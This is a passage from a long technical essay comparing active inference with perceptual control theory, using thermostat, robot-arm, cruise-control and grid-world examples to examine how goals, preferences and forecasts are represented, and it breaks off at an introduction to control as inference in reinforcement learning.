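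So the belief is a weighted average of the reading and the goal. Action reduces $F$ by changing $s$, and the drive to act is $\pi_s(m-s)$, the gap between belief and reading multiplied by the thermometer's precision. A reading of 10 °C and a goal of 20 °C give the following results.

| Precision of thermometer | Precision of goal | Belief (°C) | Gap between belief and reading | Drive to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
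| 1 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 999 | 1 | 10.01 | 0.01 | 9.99 |
| 1 | 9 | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | no limit | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/9 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |

If the goal is infinitely precise, the belief stays at 20 °C whatever the thermometer shows, and the drive is $\pi_s(20-s)$. If the heater's output is proportional to this drive, the system is the proportional controller of the heated room, with $\pi_s$ as its gain. In most published versions, the drive sets how fast the output changes, which makes the system an integral controller. Priorelli, Maggiore and colleagues (2023) write more generally, in *Modeling motor control in continuous-time Active Inference*, that an agent with an extremely precise prior never updates it and always acts instead.

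The system is also a controller at the opposite extreme, where the thermometer is so precise that the belief practically equals the reading and the drive is almost exactly $\pi_g(20-s)$. The belief then works as a perceptual signal, and the goal's precision sets the gain. The belief is a mix of the reading and the goal only between the two extremes.

With the integral version, even a low-precision goal is eventually met if the heater is strong enough, because the output keeps rising until the belief equals the reading, which happens only at 20 °C. The belief is then true. But if someone opens the window and the room can't get above 10 °C, the belief of a system with equal precisions stays at 15 °C for as long as the window is open, whereas the thermostat has no state that can be wrong in this way.

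A defender of active inference could reply that the error can be as small as one likes. In the third row of the table it is a hundredth of a degree, and the drive is as strong as in any other row. This fairly answers the charge that active inference needs large false beliefs. But the error is small because the goal contributes almost nothing to the estimate, which is also how the thermostat avoids the problem.

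### A blocked robot arm

The same thing happens in robots. In *Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control*, Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2022) simulated a two-joint arm that hit an obstacle on its way to a target and stayed stuck for three seconds. At one point, the sensor reading for the first joint was −0.355 radians and the goal was −0.2. The controller's belief was −0.304, about three degrees from the joint's actual position. An equal average of the sensor reading and the goal would have been −0.278. The belief was slightly closer to the actual position because the average also included the controller's belief that the joint was still moving slowly towards its target.

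Meanwhile the motors pushed harder because the controller was accumulating error. When the obstacle went away, the arm swung past its target. The overshoot averaged 44 percent over 100 simulated reaches with random collisions. The false belief is evidence against representing goals as predictions, but the overshoot isn't, because any integral controller can wind up like this, including the thermostat.

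It can also corrupt what the system learns. An agent that doesn't know how noisy its thermometer is can estimate the variance from the squared gap between the reading and its belief. Suppose the thermometer in the cold room is perfect, and the agent starts with both variances at one. Its belief is 15 °C, so it takes the thermometer's variance to be 25. It then trusts the thermometer less, and its belief rises to 19.6 °C. After one more round, the belief is 19.9 °C and the agent almost ignores its perfect thermometer. Baioumy and colleagues point out more generally that the learned precision no longer measures the sensor's noise. They also report false alarms in robots that use prediction errors to detect broken sensors, because a collision produces the same errors as a fault.

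They remedy this by taking the goal out of the prior belief about the state. In the revised controller, the belief is a weighted average of the sensor reading and a prediction from the previous moment, neither of which depends on the goal. The goal appears in a separate rule for choosing an action based on the belief. In the same collision tests, the typical error in the belief fell from 0.17 radians to 0.0005, and the average overshoot fell to 12 percent. The older controller finished closer to its target, though, and hardly overshot when there were no collisions.

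Baioumy and colleagues emphasise that the faults lie in the standard controller, not in active inference itself. They may be right, since the revised controller still minimises free energy. But they fixed the controller by giving the robot a perceptual signal and a reference signal.

### Ignoring the evidence that one is still

A person about to raise her arm has excellent evidence that it is hanging at her side. Her brain could remove the prediction error by accepting that evidence, and then she wouldn't move. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy raised this puzzle, and Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, calls it the action/revision problem.

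Harriet Brown and colleagues gave the best-known answer in a 2013 paper on sensory attenuation. They proposed that while the brain is moving a limb, it lowers the precision of the evidence from that limb, so that the prediction lasts long enough for the movement to fulfil it. Vance reports that in the simulations, the agent failed to move when sensory precision stayed higher than the precision of its prior beliefs, and moved more confidently as those beliefs became more precise.

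People feel their own movements less strongly. In a well-known experiment, a device pressed on people's fingers, and they tried to reproduce the force by pressing with the other hand. They pressed too hard, as if their own push felt weaker than the device's. They were much more accurate when they controlled the force with a joystick. Brown and colleagues reproduced the mistake in simulation. When they removed the attenuation, the simulated agent judged the force correctly but drew false conclusions about what had caused it.

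This is good evidence for attenuation, but it has an older explanation. A brain that sends commands could use an efference copy to predict the resulting sensation and subtract some of it. That would also make a person's own push feel weak, without requiring her to believe anything false about where her hand is.

The one-variable case also complicates the proposal, because attenuation weakens the drive to act. In the last row of the table, the thermometer's precision drops to a ninth, and the belief rises from 15 to 19 °C. But the drive falls from 5 to 1, because the same precision multiplies the error that produces the action. Making the goal more precise instead gives the same belief with nine times as much drive as attenuation does. So attenuation helps only if the brain can reduce the weight of evidence in its belief without weakening the reflex to the same extent. This may be possible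 in the larger models, which have many precisions to adjust, but it is an extra requirement.

Precision is useful in other simulations. Priorelli and colleagues describe one in which an agent already intends to reach for a target but has to wait for a signal. The agent moves only after the signal comes and its precisions change. Without a mechanism like this, forming an intention would always trigger the movement.

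Vance accepts that a shift in precision could start a movement, but doubts that it can explain corrections made during the movement. In active inference, the pathways that carry the predicted position also carry the estimate of the actual position. They would have to switch between the two many times in a single reach, and it is unclear what would keep track of the desired path while they represented the actual one. Vance's objection applies the difficulty that Yon, Heyes and Press raised to the neural pathways.

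Some evidence favours the idea that reflexes move the body to match beliefs about it. In the rubber hand illusion, a person sees a fake hand near her own hidden hand and comes to feel that it is hers. Priorelli and colleagues report that people then tend to push towards the fake hand without realising it, sometimes after experimenters tell them to keep still. Suppose her real hand is at 0 cm, the fake one is at 15 cm, and she perceives her hand at 5 cm. If her reflexes move her hand to where she perceives it, they push it towards the fake hand, as people do in the illusion. A simple controller with a reference of 0 cm would register a 5 cm error and push away from the fake hand.

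Control theorists could answer that she is controlling a different perception, the mismatch between the hand she sees and the hand she feels, with a reference of zero. Moving towards the fake hand reduces that mismatch. The answer is reasonable, though it would be more convincing if someone had used it to predict the direction of the push beforehand.

### Deriving a standard controller

The strong-prior extreme gives either a proportional or an integral controller, but not the three-term combination standard in industry. Baltieri and Buckley (2019) derived the full combination in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, using a car's cruise control as their example.

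Their agent has a model in which the car's speed $x$ returns by itself to the target $\eta$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\alpha(x-\eta)$$

In the simulations, $\alpha$ is 100,000, so the agent believes that any departure from the target disappears almost at once. It also gives its sensors little precision compared with this model. Its belief about the speed is therefore always practically equal to the target. The agent senses the speed $y$, its rate of change $y'$ and the rate of change of that, $y''$, each with its own precision. Baltieri and Buckley also assume that action affects all three equally, which isn't true of cars, but a controller's model doesn't have to be accurate to work. With a constant target, the action $a$ then changes at the rate

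$$\frac{da}{dt} = \pi_0(\eta-y) - \pi_1 y' - \pi_2 y''$$

If $e = \eta - y$ is the error, then $-y'$ is how fast the error changes, and $-y''$ is how fast that rate changes. Adding everything up over time gives

$$a = \pi_1 e + \pi_0\int e\,dt + \pi_2\frac{de}{dt}$$

apart from a constant. This is the standard controller. The precision of the speed reading has become the integral gain, and the precision of the acceleration reading has become the proportional gain. *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020) reaches the two-term version in a similar way, by shrinking the time that the belief takes to reach the target until the belief simply sits there.

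In the simulation, the target was 10 km/h and the agent's model included no wind. When a wind started, the car's speed changed briefly and then returned to the target. The derivation also suggests a way to choose the gains, which engineers often find by trial and error. The agent can adjust its precisions while it drives to keep free energy low. Simulated cars that did this responded faster to the wind but became more sensitive to sensor noise, and Baltieri and Buckley had to stop the adjustment at a set time.

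So we can describe a cruise control as an agent that believes it is already travelling at the right speed. This description doesn't change what the controller does, and it doesn't mean that every cruise control has such a belief. On a hill too steep for its engine, the car might slow to 6 km/h while the supposed belief stayed at 10. A state that always equals the target, whatever the speedometer shows, carries no information about the car's speed.

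The agent in the block-moving simulation, which reached its target despite very poor estimates, has a more elaborate false belief, that a spring pulls the block to the target and a damper slows it down. *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* compares this agent with a conventional system that first estimates the block's position and then decides how to push. The conventional system had accurate estimates until an unexpected force appeared, and then it drifted away from the target, while the agent with the imaginary spring stayed on course.

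The paper attributes the success to integral action, which the conventional system lacked. An engineer can add integral action to a system with accurate estimates, so the result doesn't show that false beliefs make agents robust. The paper also claims that an agent must perceive inaccurately in order to act, because an agent whose predictions matched its sensations would merely mirror its world. This holds for an agent that acts only on the gap between its belief and its sensations. The thermostat and the robot arm that Baioumy's group repaired act on the gap between perception and reference, so they can act even when their perception is accurate.

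### Testing a glossary

If the equations agree this often, the theories may differ only in their words. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued this in Slate Star Codex's *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019), calling the two "fundamentally the same paradigm." In his glossary, Friston's prediction is Powers's set point or reference level, and prediction error and surprise are both deviation from the set point. Going indoors because you are cold can be described as correcting a prediction error about your temperature or as bringing it back to its set point.

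Alexander himself noticed a problem with this account, since in Antarctica he would certainly predict that he was going to be uncomfortably cold. He took Friston to mean an unconscious prediction in the nervous system, and thought "set point" was the clearer term. But then the person in Antarctica makes two predictions, a conscious one that she revises when she sees the weather report and an unconscious one that stays the same and leads her to go indoors.

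We can test the glossary by checking how each item behaves when the evidence contradicts it. In the cold room, the reference signal stays at 20. The belief $m$ settles at 15, 11, or 19, depending on the precisions, so it isn't a reference signal except at the strong-prior extreme. The prior $g$ also stays at 20, so it is the better match. The glossary would then need another entry for $m$, but Powers's basic loop has nothing that corresponds to it.

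Even the match with $g$ is imperfect, because in larger models a prior is itself a belief that depends on a level above. Suppose $g$ can change, and the level above predicts that it should be 20. With equal precisions throughout and a reading of 10 °C, free energy is lowest when $m$ is 13.3 and $g$ is 16.7, so the cold room lowers the goal. In Powers's hierarchy, a shortfall raises the lower loop's reference instead. When a heavy bag made the driver's hand sag, the higher loop raised the height reference. Active inference can still get the room to 20 °C if the heater is strong enough, because the action builds up and the goal recovers as the room warms. But a researcher who could record the intermediate signal would see it move in different directions in the two systems.

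Alexander's glossary works best for predictions that evidence can't change. Critics of active inference ask why an agent that wants to avoid surprise doesn't lie in a dark room forever. The usual answer is that it has built-in predictions of light, food and company, which the dark room would violate. Vance thinks this works for something like blood sugar, where the body can keep predicting the same level however low it falls. Such a prediction is effectively a set point, but people have to be able to change most of their goals. *Deriving time-averaged active inference from control principles* (Sennesh et al., 2022) points out that control theorists would call the trajectories in some versions of active inference reference signals. It writes its own as a reference model, separate from the model that explains the agent's sensations.

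### Objections from control theory and from prediction

Parr and colleagues see active inference and perceptual control theory as largely compatible. They derive Powers's basic loop from their own equations by assuming that the body responds so quickly that sensation depends directly on action. They acknowledge that other researchers disagree, citing a 2025 paper by Mansell, Gulrez and Landman, *The prediction illusion: perceptual control mechanisms that fool the observer*. A commenter posting under Mansell's name on Alexander's blog had made a similar objection, that Powers saw living things as fundamentally controlling rather than predicting. Control theorists have in mind cases like the fielder who gets to where the ball will land just by keeping its image rising steadily.

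The equations of active inference are more general than Powers's loop, since they include it as a special case, but this doesn't show that the brain contains the extra terms. The theories also aren't equivalent where they overlap, because they differ on perception. For Powers, a perceptual signal is a transformation of sensory input, while in active inference it also includes what the agent expected. The original form of active inference therefore implies that someone whose arm is stuck should feel it to be closer to its target than it is.

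But finding that bias wouldn't refute Powers, because in his early papers the brain can mix a replayed reference into present perception. Nine parts perception to one part reference gives the same weighted average, 11 °C in the cold room. The theories differ in what happens next. In his, the mixture makes the higher loop stop early, whereas in active inference the reflex acts to bring sensation into line with the mixture.

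Vance has a different objection to active inference. He accepts that the brain constantly predicts its sensations and tries to keep the errors small, but rejects the idea that those predictions move the body. His evidence comes from people who have lost the nerve fibres that carry signals about muscle length. One such man, with his eyes closed, made much larger errors than other people when he reached slowly or at a natural speed, but not when he reached fast. Another, known as G.O., could draw figures of eight in the air but couldn't grasp a pen. He could still drive his old car, even at night, but couldn't learn to drive a new one.

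Friston and his colleagues had argued that such patients can still move because, with no signal from the muscle to compare it with, the whole prediction counts as error and goes to the muscle. Vance replies that this doesn't explain how they move accurately. If the prediction is 12 and the muscle's signal is 10, the error is normally 2. Without the signal it is 12, which should produce a very different movement. The patients might learn to send different predictions, but Vance knows of no evidence that they go through a period of relearning. And if G.O. could relearn so much, it is odd that he couldn't learn to drive the new car.

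This is a serious objection, though it also applies to Powers and Feldman. In any theory where the last step is a loop through the muscle's own sensors, losing those sensors should change the output just as much. Many of the patients' difficulties are also what a feedback theory would predict. For example, Parr and colleagues point out that people who lose this sense can develop slow, wandering movements in their outstretched arms when they close their eyes.

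In Vance's alternative, one pathway carries ordinary commands to the muscles, and another uses copies of those commands to predict the resulting sensations. The action produces the predicted sensations on time, so it prevents a prediction error instead of correcting one. This is close to Grice's view of intention, on which a person first makes up her mind and then infers what she will do. If someone holds her arm down, she can correct her prediction and still try again, because the command to lift the arm didn't come from the prediction.

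## Separating preferences from forecasts in active inference

The dark-room problem is the question of why an agent that avoids surprise would ever leave a dark room. In early versions of active inference, the answer was that the agent has built-in predictions, such as that its stomach will be full. Later versions represent the agent's preferences separately, so its forecasts can be accurate.

### Why leave the dark room?

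A pure predictor in a dark room could learn to predict its own hunger, so hunger alone wouldn't make it leave. After a day or so, an empty stomach would be no more surprising than the darkness. For hunger to drive it out, the built-in prediction of a full stomach has to resist revision. The psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected in 2020 that this account is close to trivial. On this account, people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, and a theorist could explain giving to charity the same way.

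Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that an agent needs optimistic predictions to act at all. An animal's body keeps predicting adequate blood sugar during a famine, which makes the animal look for food. People acquire other predictions by repeating an action until it becomes a habit, or from parents and friends. The most precise prediction at the time works as the goal. In a hunger striker, political expectations have temporarily become more precise than expectations about the stomach.

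This gives the theory some content, because psychologists can study how people pick up expectations. But the only sign that the hunger striker's political expectations are more precise is that she isn't eating, so their precision can't explain her fast unless someone measures that precision another way. Placebo experiments come closer to doing this, because experimenters can change how confident people are of pain relief and see how much relief follows. Pain relief is an unusual goal, though, because expecting it helps to produce it.

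Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that evidence can gradually weaken a goal. Their example is a child who thinks of herself as brilliant at maths, discovers that she isn't, and lowers her expectations. Some children do react that way, but another child might reach the same conclusion about her ability and start practising every evening because she still wants to be good at maths. If a single state represents both her goal and her estimate of her ability, it is hard to explain how she differs from the first child.

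An agent that relies on optimism must also be wrong about its surroundings whenever they are bad. A hungry animal in a barren valley must keep expecting to find food there. In a 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues, which Junker and colleagues describe, the agent first watched a successful sequence of movements without being able to act. Once it could act, it made its observations match what it had learned to expect. The agent reached the goal only because someone had first shown it an unusually favorable sample of the world.

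### A forecast for each plan

In 2015 Friston and colleagues published a different kind of model, in which time passes in steps and the agent compares several plans, called policies. Each policy is a sequence of actions, and the agent forecasts what would happen if it followed each one. It bases these forecasts on two tables that it can learn from experience. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, and table B gives the probability of each next state after each action. A third table, C, holds the preference distribution, which gives a high probability to outcomes the agent favours and a low one to outcomes it doesn't.

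The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, and a lower score is better. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give a version with preferences over states. For a plan $\pi$ and a single step, it is

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\ln\frac{Q(s\mid\pi)}{P^*(s)}}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\,H[P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}} - \text{novelty}$$

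where $Q(s\mid\pi)$ is the forecast probability of state $s$ under the plan and $P^*(s)$ is its preferred probability. Risk is the divergence of the forecast from the preference, and it is zero when the two match. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations $o$ would be even if the agent knew which state it was in, measured by their entropy $H$. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about tables A and B. For a longer plan, the agent adds up the scores of the steps.

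Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel and prefers success to failure at 0.99 to 0.01. It forecasts that plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.1. Leaving out ambiguity and novelty, the scores are

$$G(A) = 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.99} + 0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.01} \approx 2.62$$

$$G(B) = 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.99} + 0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.01} \approx 3.82$$

The robot takes plan A, although it forecasts a 70 percent chance of failure. It doesn't need to raise its forecast of success to act, because it only has to rank A above B.

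In the full model, the agent uses the scores to give each plan a probability proportional to $e^{-G(\pi)-F(\pi)}$, where $F(\pi)$ measures how badly the plan fits what the agent has observed so far. If both plans fit equally well, the robot gives plan A a probability of 77 percent and plan B 23 percent. A robot that always chooses the more probable plan would take plan A every time, while one that samples a plan from these probabilities would take plan B about 23 percent of the time.

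The other terms can change the decision. Suppose plan A would leave the robot facing a broken sign that shows one of four numbers at random. This adds $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, to plan A's ambiguity and brings its score to 4.00. The robot then takes plan B, even though plan B is less likely to succeed and the sign has nothing to do with the parcel. Novelty instead makes a plan more attractive if the robot would learn from it.

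The agent in the dark room can now leave without an optimistic forecast. Suppose its preferences assign a probability of 0.99 to having eaten and 0.01 to being hungry. If it is certain to go hungry in the room and has an even chance of finding food outside, staying has a risk of 4.61 and leaving has a risk of 1.61. Ambiguity wouldn't drive it out, since it knows exactly what it will see in the room, and novelty would do so only until it had nothing left to learn. Sun and Firestone could still ask why it prefers food. Whoever builds the model has to specify that preference, just as someone has to set a thermostat.

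### Has desire come back?

In their 2022 textbook on active inference, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston describe such an agent as having an "implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences". The delivery robot can't believe this in the ordinary sense. Its chance of success is 0.3 under one plan and 0.1 under the other, so its overall chance is between 0.1 and 0.3. It would contradict itself if it also believed that it would succeed with probability 0.99. A planner can, however, suppose that it has succeeded, without believing it, and work out which plan would most probably have led to that success.

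Junker and colleagues, quoting the textbook, point out that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution. Whether a distribution works like an ordinary belief depends on how the agent uses it. Table C works like a desire because the agent uses it as the standard for ranking plans and because, in most of these models, evidence about the environment doesn't change it.

They illustrate this with an agent that prefers to see red and dislikes seeing blue. As it explores, it finds only blue, so it learns to expect blue everywhere, but its preference for red doesn't change. The preference may not help it much, since every plan now leads to blue and has the same risk of 4.61 (if it prefers red with probability 0.99). But the agent can prefer red without falsely expecting to see it.

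Junker and colleagues divide predictive theories of the mind into two kinds. In "optimistic" theories, predictions that resist revision drive action, and there is only one kind of mental state. In "preference" theories, the agent chooses plans by expected free energy. Junker and colleagues conclude that only the second kind can explain enough of human action, including planning and changes in what people value, but that it has to add a state that works like a desire. Such a theory is much like older ones that keep values and probabilities separate.

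Colin Klein, whose example of a thirsty agent required an endless list of exceptions, had already argued in 2018 that predictions don't motivate anyone. Andy Clark answered in 2020 that a desire is a prediction of what the agent would sense if it acted in a certain way, and that precision gives the prediction its motivating force. But someone who is fasting can be quite sure that a sandwich would taste good and still not intend to eat it, so precision has to explain the difference between her and someone who reaches for the sandwich. Junker and colleagues warn that if the agent can adjust precision as it sees fit, the theory reintroduces the will without explaining it.

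In 2020, Yon and colleagues thought that models with several time steps might restore the distinction, because these models contain separate predictions about the world and about the agent's own actions. They added that nobody had yet interpreted the models in this way. The robot example suggests that predictions about action are not quite the same as desires. The robot's 77 percent for plan A is a prediction about its own action, but it depends on both the forecasts and the preference, so it is more like a decision than a desire. In 2022, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued that some terms in the mathematics of expected free energy do function like desires.

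One could resist this by appealing to the free energy principle, according to which anything that persists will appear to minimise free energy. Friston has sometimes concluded from the principle that goals and desires don't really exist. On the reading that Junker and colleagues find harmless, the principle only redescribes things. It would apply to rocks and drops of oil as well as to people, and would leave open what mechanism each has. That seems right for the robot, where table C is a part that an engineer can delete, and without it the robot would have no reason to prefer plan A to plan B.

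Their argument from ties is weaker. A hungry donkey stands halfway between two equally good bales of hay, and they argue that a brain that had only equally precise predictions couldn't choose one. They reject random noise as an answer because noise would make the options unequal. But a small random difference would be enough for the donkey to choose, and preference theories need some way to break ties too.

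### Learning preferences by counting

Keeping preferences in their own table doesn't separate them from forecasts if the agent updates the table like a forecast. In a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and colleagues, the agent first explores and learns how its environment works. Then it starts counting outcomes and comes to prefer those it has observed most often.

Junker and colleagues imagine this agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It can't read the menu, so it orders at random and keeps a tally. By chance it orders spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, which raises its preference for spaghetti and makes it order spaghetti again. Before long it eats only spaghetti. The taste never affects its preference, whereas a person can dislike a dish after one bite or get tired of a favourite.

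In the simulations, agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can have such results. When an agent learns this way, its preferences and expectations shape each other, so the two tables end up with much the same content. Under this rule, someone who loses most of her chess games would come to want to lose. To avoid this, the agent needs a rule that changes preferences in response to something other than frequency, such as taste, pain or reward.

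### "Beliefs about the future" and "believing in"

The same dispute took place on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described a lizard that goes to warm spots when it is cold and cool spots when it is hot. Byrnes thought the simpler account is that the lizard learns from rewards. One can also describe it as predicting that its body temperature will stay constant and acting to make this true, but he thought this only adds confusion.

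*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* defends active inference and states that "Goals are just beliefs about the future." Its author explains in the comments that "belief" is a technical term for a probability distribution. Under that definition, the slogan doesn't imply that an agent expects to reach its goals. When a commenter asked why not use a utility function instead, which scores how good each outcome is, the author replied that real goals are almost never sharp. That is true, but a utility function can also change as gradually as needed.

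Byrnes's best argument is that a brain needs different methods to improve its predictions and its actions, because after a mistake the outcome shows what the right prediction would have been but not what the right action would have been. If you predict rain and the sun shines, you learn that you should have predicted sun. But if you knock on a door and nobody answers, you don't learn whether you should have telephoned, waited or gone round the back. The reply is that prediction and action work together inside one brain, and that people should also study them as a whole. Byrnes could agree with that without giving up his argument.

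The post also concedes that the free energy principle, as its author now understands it, concerns only beliefs about the present, so it doesn't explain where preferences come from. Active inference has to add them as an assumption.

In *Believing In* (2024), Anna Salamon describes a test session for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. She asked volunteers to write down something they believed, expecting predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She used to think this was a mistake, but she now thinks believing and "believing in" are two useful attitudes with similar names. A belief is like a bet on something the believer doesn't affect, while "believing in" something is more like backing it on a crowdfunding site.

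Her example is a difficult email. It helps her to "believe in" finishing it in three hours, because this tells her roughly how long to spend looking for a word or rewriting a paragraph. Three hours is how long the email would take if the printer worked and nobody phoned. It is a poor prediction, because many things could make the email take longer and almost nothing could make it quicker. She can predict a longer time and still write as if she had three hours.

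Salamon says she learned to keep her preferences separate from her forecasts partly by playing difficult games for about twenty hours, trying her hardest to win while knowing she probably wouldn't. At first this was hard because each miss felt like a blow to her ego. This is one person's account of her own mind, but it describes what the delivery robot does and suggests that people may need practice to do the same. It may also explain why some people feel they have to expect success, if a low forecast makes them dread failure.

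"Believing in" something involves more than having a preference distribution. Salamon might prefer a world in which she had written a novel, yet put no time into writing one. Someone who believes in a bakery puts money and effort into it and expects good results from doing so for a while, even if she wouldn't be too surprised to see it close. Believing in something therefore combines a target, a commitment to it, and a forecast that the commitment will be worthwhile. That forecast can be favourable even when the bakery's prospects are poor, just as the robot's plan can be the best one available and still probably fail.

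### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Researchers who build these agents have to choose the numbers in the preference distribution, and Torresan and colleagues tested the effect of this choice. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid of tiles and had to reach the bottom right corner. Each attempt lasted five steps, including the starting position, so an agent made four moves. Each move could go in four directions, which gives 256 possible plans, but only the six plans with two moves right and two moves down reach the goal. The agents could always see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move would take them.

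The preference distributions differed in two ways. A hard goal puts nearly all the preferred probability on one tile, while a soft goal spreads it out, with more on tiles closer to the target. A shaped goal has a different target tile at each step, marking out a route, while an unshaped goal has the final tile as its target at every step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind for 200 attempts.

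| Preference | Results |
|---|---|
| Hard, shaped | All ten agents succeeded in every attempt from the eighth onwards |
| Soft, shaped | Slower to learn; some agents still failed in several attempts after the seventeenth |
| Soft, unshaped | Sharp drop around attempt 50, then at least 60 percent succeeded in most attempts |
| Hard, unshaped | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

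The unshaped agents with soft goals reached the target 15 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for those with hard goals. These seem to be shares of all time steps. If so, a perfect agent would score 20 percent, because it could be on the target only at the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, a difference this small doesn't mean much. The advantage of shaping is much clearer, but the shaped agents were following a route that the designers had chosen. The unshaped agents found all six routes and learned more about the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but didn't test this.

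The strangest result was that the unshaped agents often gave better scores to plans that fail than to plans that work. This happens because risk compares whole distributions, so a vague forecast can be closer to the preference than a definite forecast of the wrong tile. As an invented example, suppose a hard goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the final tile and 0.01 to each of the other eight. A familiar plan that works passes through three other tiles first. Those steps have a risk of 4.61 each and the last has a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has no idea where an unfamiliar plan leads, it forecasts an equal chance of every tile at every step, for a risk of 1.91 per step and a total of only 7.6.

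Shaping solves this because the familiar plan then matches the target at every step, and its total risk falls to 0.3. Torresan and colleagues propose soft goals as another way to limit the problem, but they don't limit it in this example. If the preference were completely even, the unfamiliar plan would have no risk, while the familiar one would have a risk of 8.8.

The agents also had some protection against the mistake. Unfamiliar plans fitted the agents' observations badly, which counted against those plans. At each step, the agents also added up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended a given move and made the move with the highest total, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six good plans together usually outweighed a single bad one. When they didn't, the agents went the wrong way, which caused the drops in performance. Moving right and moving down were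 equally good at the start, so the unshaped agents gave them almost equal probability and took whichever was slightly more probable.

### Preference distributions and reference levels

Torresan and colleagues describe risk as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent, which could also describe an error signal. Like a reference signal, a fixed preference distribution does not change in response to evidence. But a distribution can contain much more information than a reference level, which is a single number.

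A preference distribution can specify how good a partial success is. In the heated room with the open window, the heater can reach 10 °C at full power, and without it the room falls to 0 °C. Suppose an agent's preferred probability halves with every degree away from 20 °C. Then forecasting 0 °C with certainty has a risk about 6.9 higher than forecasting 10 °C with certainty, so the agent runs the heater and correctly forecasts 10 °C. If the agent instead has a hard goal of 20 °C and assigns the same tiny probability to every other temperature, 10 °C and 0 °C are equally bad and it has no reason to heat the room, whereas the thermostat keeps heating.

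A distribution can also express trade-offs. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish two things that theorists of intelligent behaviour mean by free energy. One measures how far an agent's beliefs and plans depart from a reference model. The other balances an average cost against entropy, and it is lowest for the distribution

$$P(z) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(z)}}{Z}$$

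where $E(z)$ is the cost of outcome $z$, $\beta$ sets how strongly costs count, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A designer can use the same formula to turn costs into preferences. Suppose being cold costs 2, using a lot of fuel costs 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The preferred probabilities are then 0.64 for warm and cheap, 0.24 for warm and expensive, 0.09 for cold and cheap, and 0.03 for cold and expensive. The agent will pay for fuel if that is the only way to be warm. Two control loops, one with a reference for temperature and one with a reference for fuel, would pull the heater in opposite directions and settle at a compromise that depends on their gains.

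However, a robot that prefers success at 0.7 doesn't just want it less than one that prefers it at 0.99, as we can see from the risks.

| Forecast chance of success | Risk, preferring success at 0.99 | Risk, preferring success at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.78 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 2.62 | 0.34 |

The second robot likes a plan best if it succeeds 70 percent of the time, and it would choose a plan that usually fails over one that always works. Both preferences come from the same costs, 0 for success and 1 for failure, with $\beta$ at 4.6 for the first robot and 0.85 for the second. The trouble is that risk equals an average cost minus the entropy of the forecast:

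$$\text{risk} = -\sum_s Q(s\mid\pi)\ln P^*(s) - H[Q(s\mid\pi)]$$

The second term rewards uncertainty for its own sake, which is also why the agents on the grid favored plans whose outcomes they had no information about. This might be a sensible way to plan a month of dinners for someone who wants fish on about 70 percent of evenings, but it makes no sense for delivering a parcel. A designer can reduce the effect by making the preferences sharper, or remove it by dropping the entropy term, which leaves an ordinary average of costs.

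The same problem arises when the goal is a range. If any temperature from 18 to 22 °C is acceptable, a designer might assign a probability of 0.19 to each of the five whole degrees and spread the remaining 0.05 over all other temperatures. A plan that holds the room at exactly 20 °C then has a risk of 1.66, while a plan that leaves the room equally likely to be at any of the five has a risk of 0.05. The occupant would be comfortable either way, but the agent would give up something else to keep the temperature uncertain. By contrast, a thermostat set to this range does nothing until the temperature leaves it.

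On the other hand, a reference of 20 °C can't by itself rank a plan that reliably gives 19 °C against one that gives either 20 °C or 0 °C with equal chances. To rank them, the agent needs a model that forecasts what each plan would do and a way to weigh one possible error against another. The number of plans also grows quickly with their length. The agents on the grid had 256 plans for four moves, and for ten moves there would be over a million. A feedback loop doesn't need a list of plans. A robot could use a preference distribution to choose its route and a feedback loop to keep its wheels on a reference heading.

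## Goal representations in artificial agents

A robot that ranks plans against a preference distribution represents its goal separately from its forecasts. Many artificial agents work differently. Some infer their actions from the assumption that they have succeeded. Others generate a picture of success and search for movements that lead to it, and still others work towards a number that someone has set. These designs can behave alike while a task is going well, but they behave differently when success depends on luck or the goal is out of reach.

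### Assuming success

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its total reward over an episode is its return. Control as inference turns the choice of an action into a question about probability: if the episode went well, what did the agent probably do? Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the method with a model that has a yes-or-no variable $O_t$ for every time step, where $O_t=1$ means that the step was optimal. Its probability depends on the reward $R$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$:

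$$p(O_t=1\mid s,a)=e^{R(s,a)}$$

The agent assumes that every step was optimal and calculates how probable each action is under that assumption. This works well if each action has only one possible outcome, because the episode with the highest return is then the most probable.

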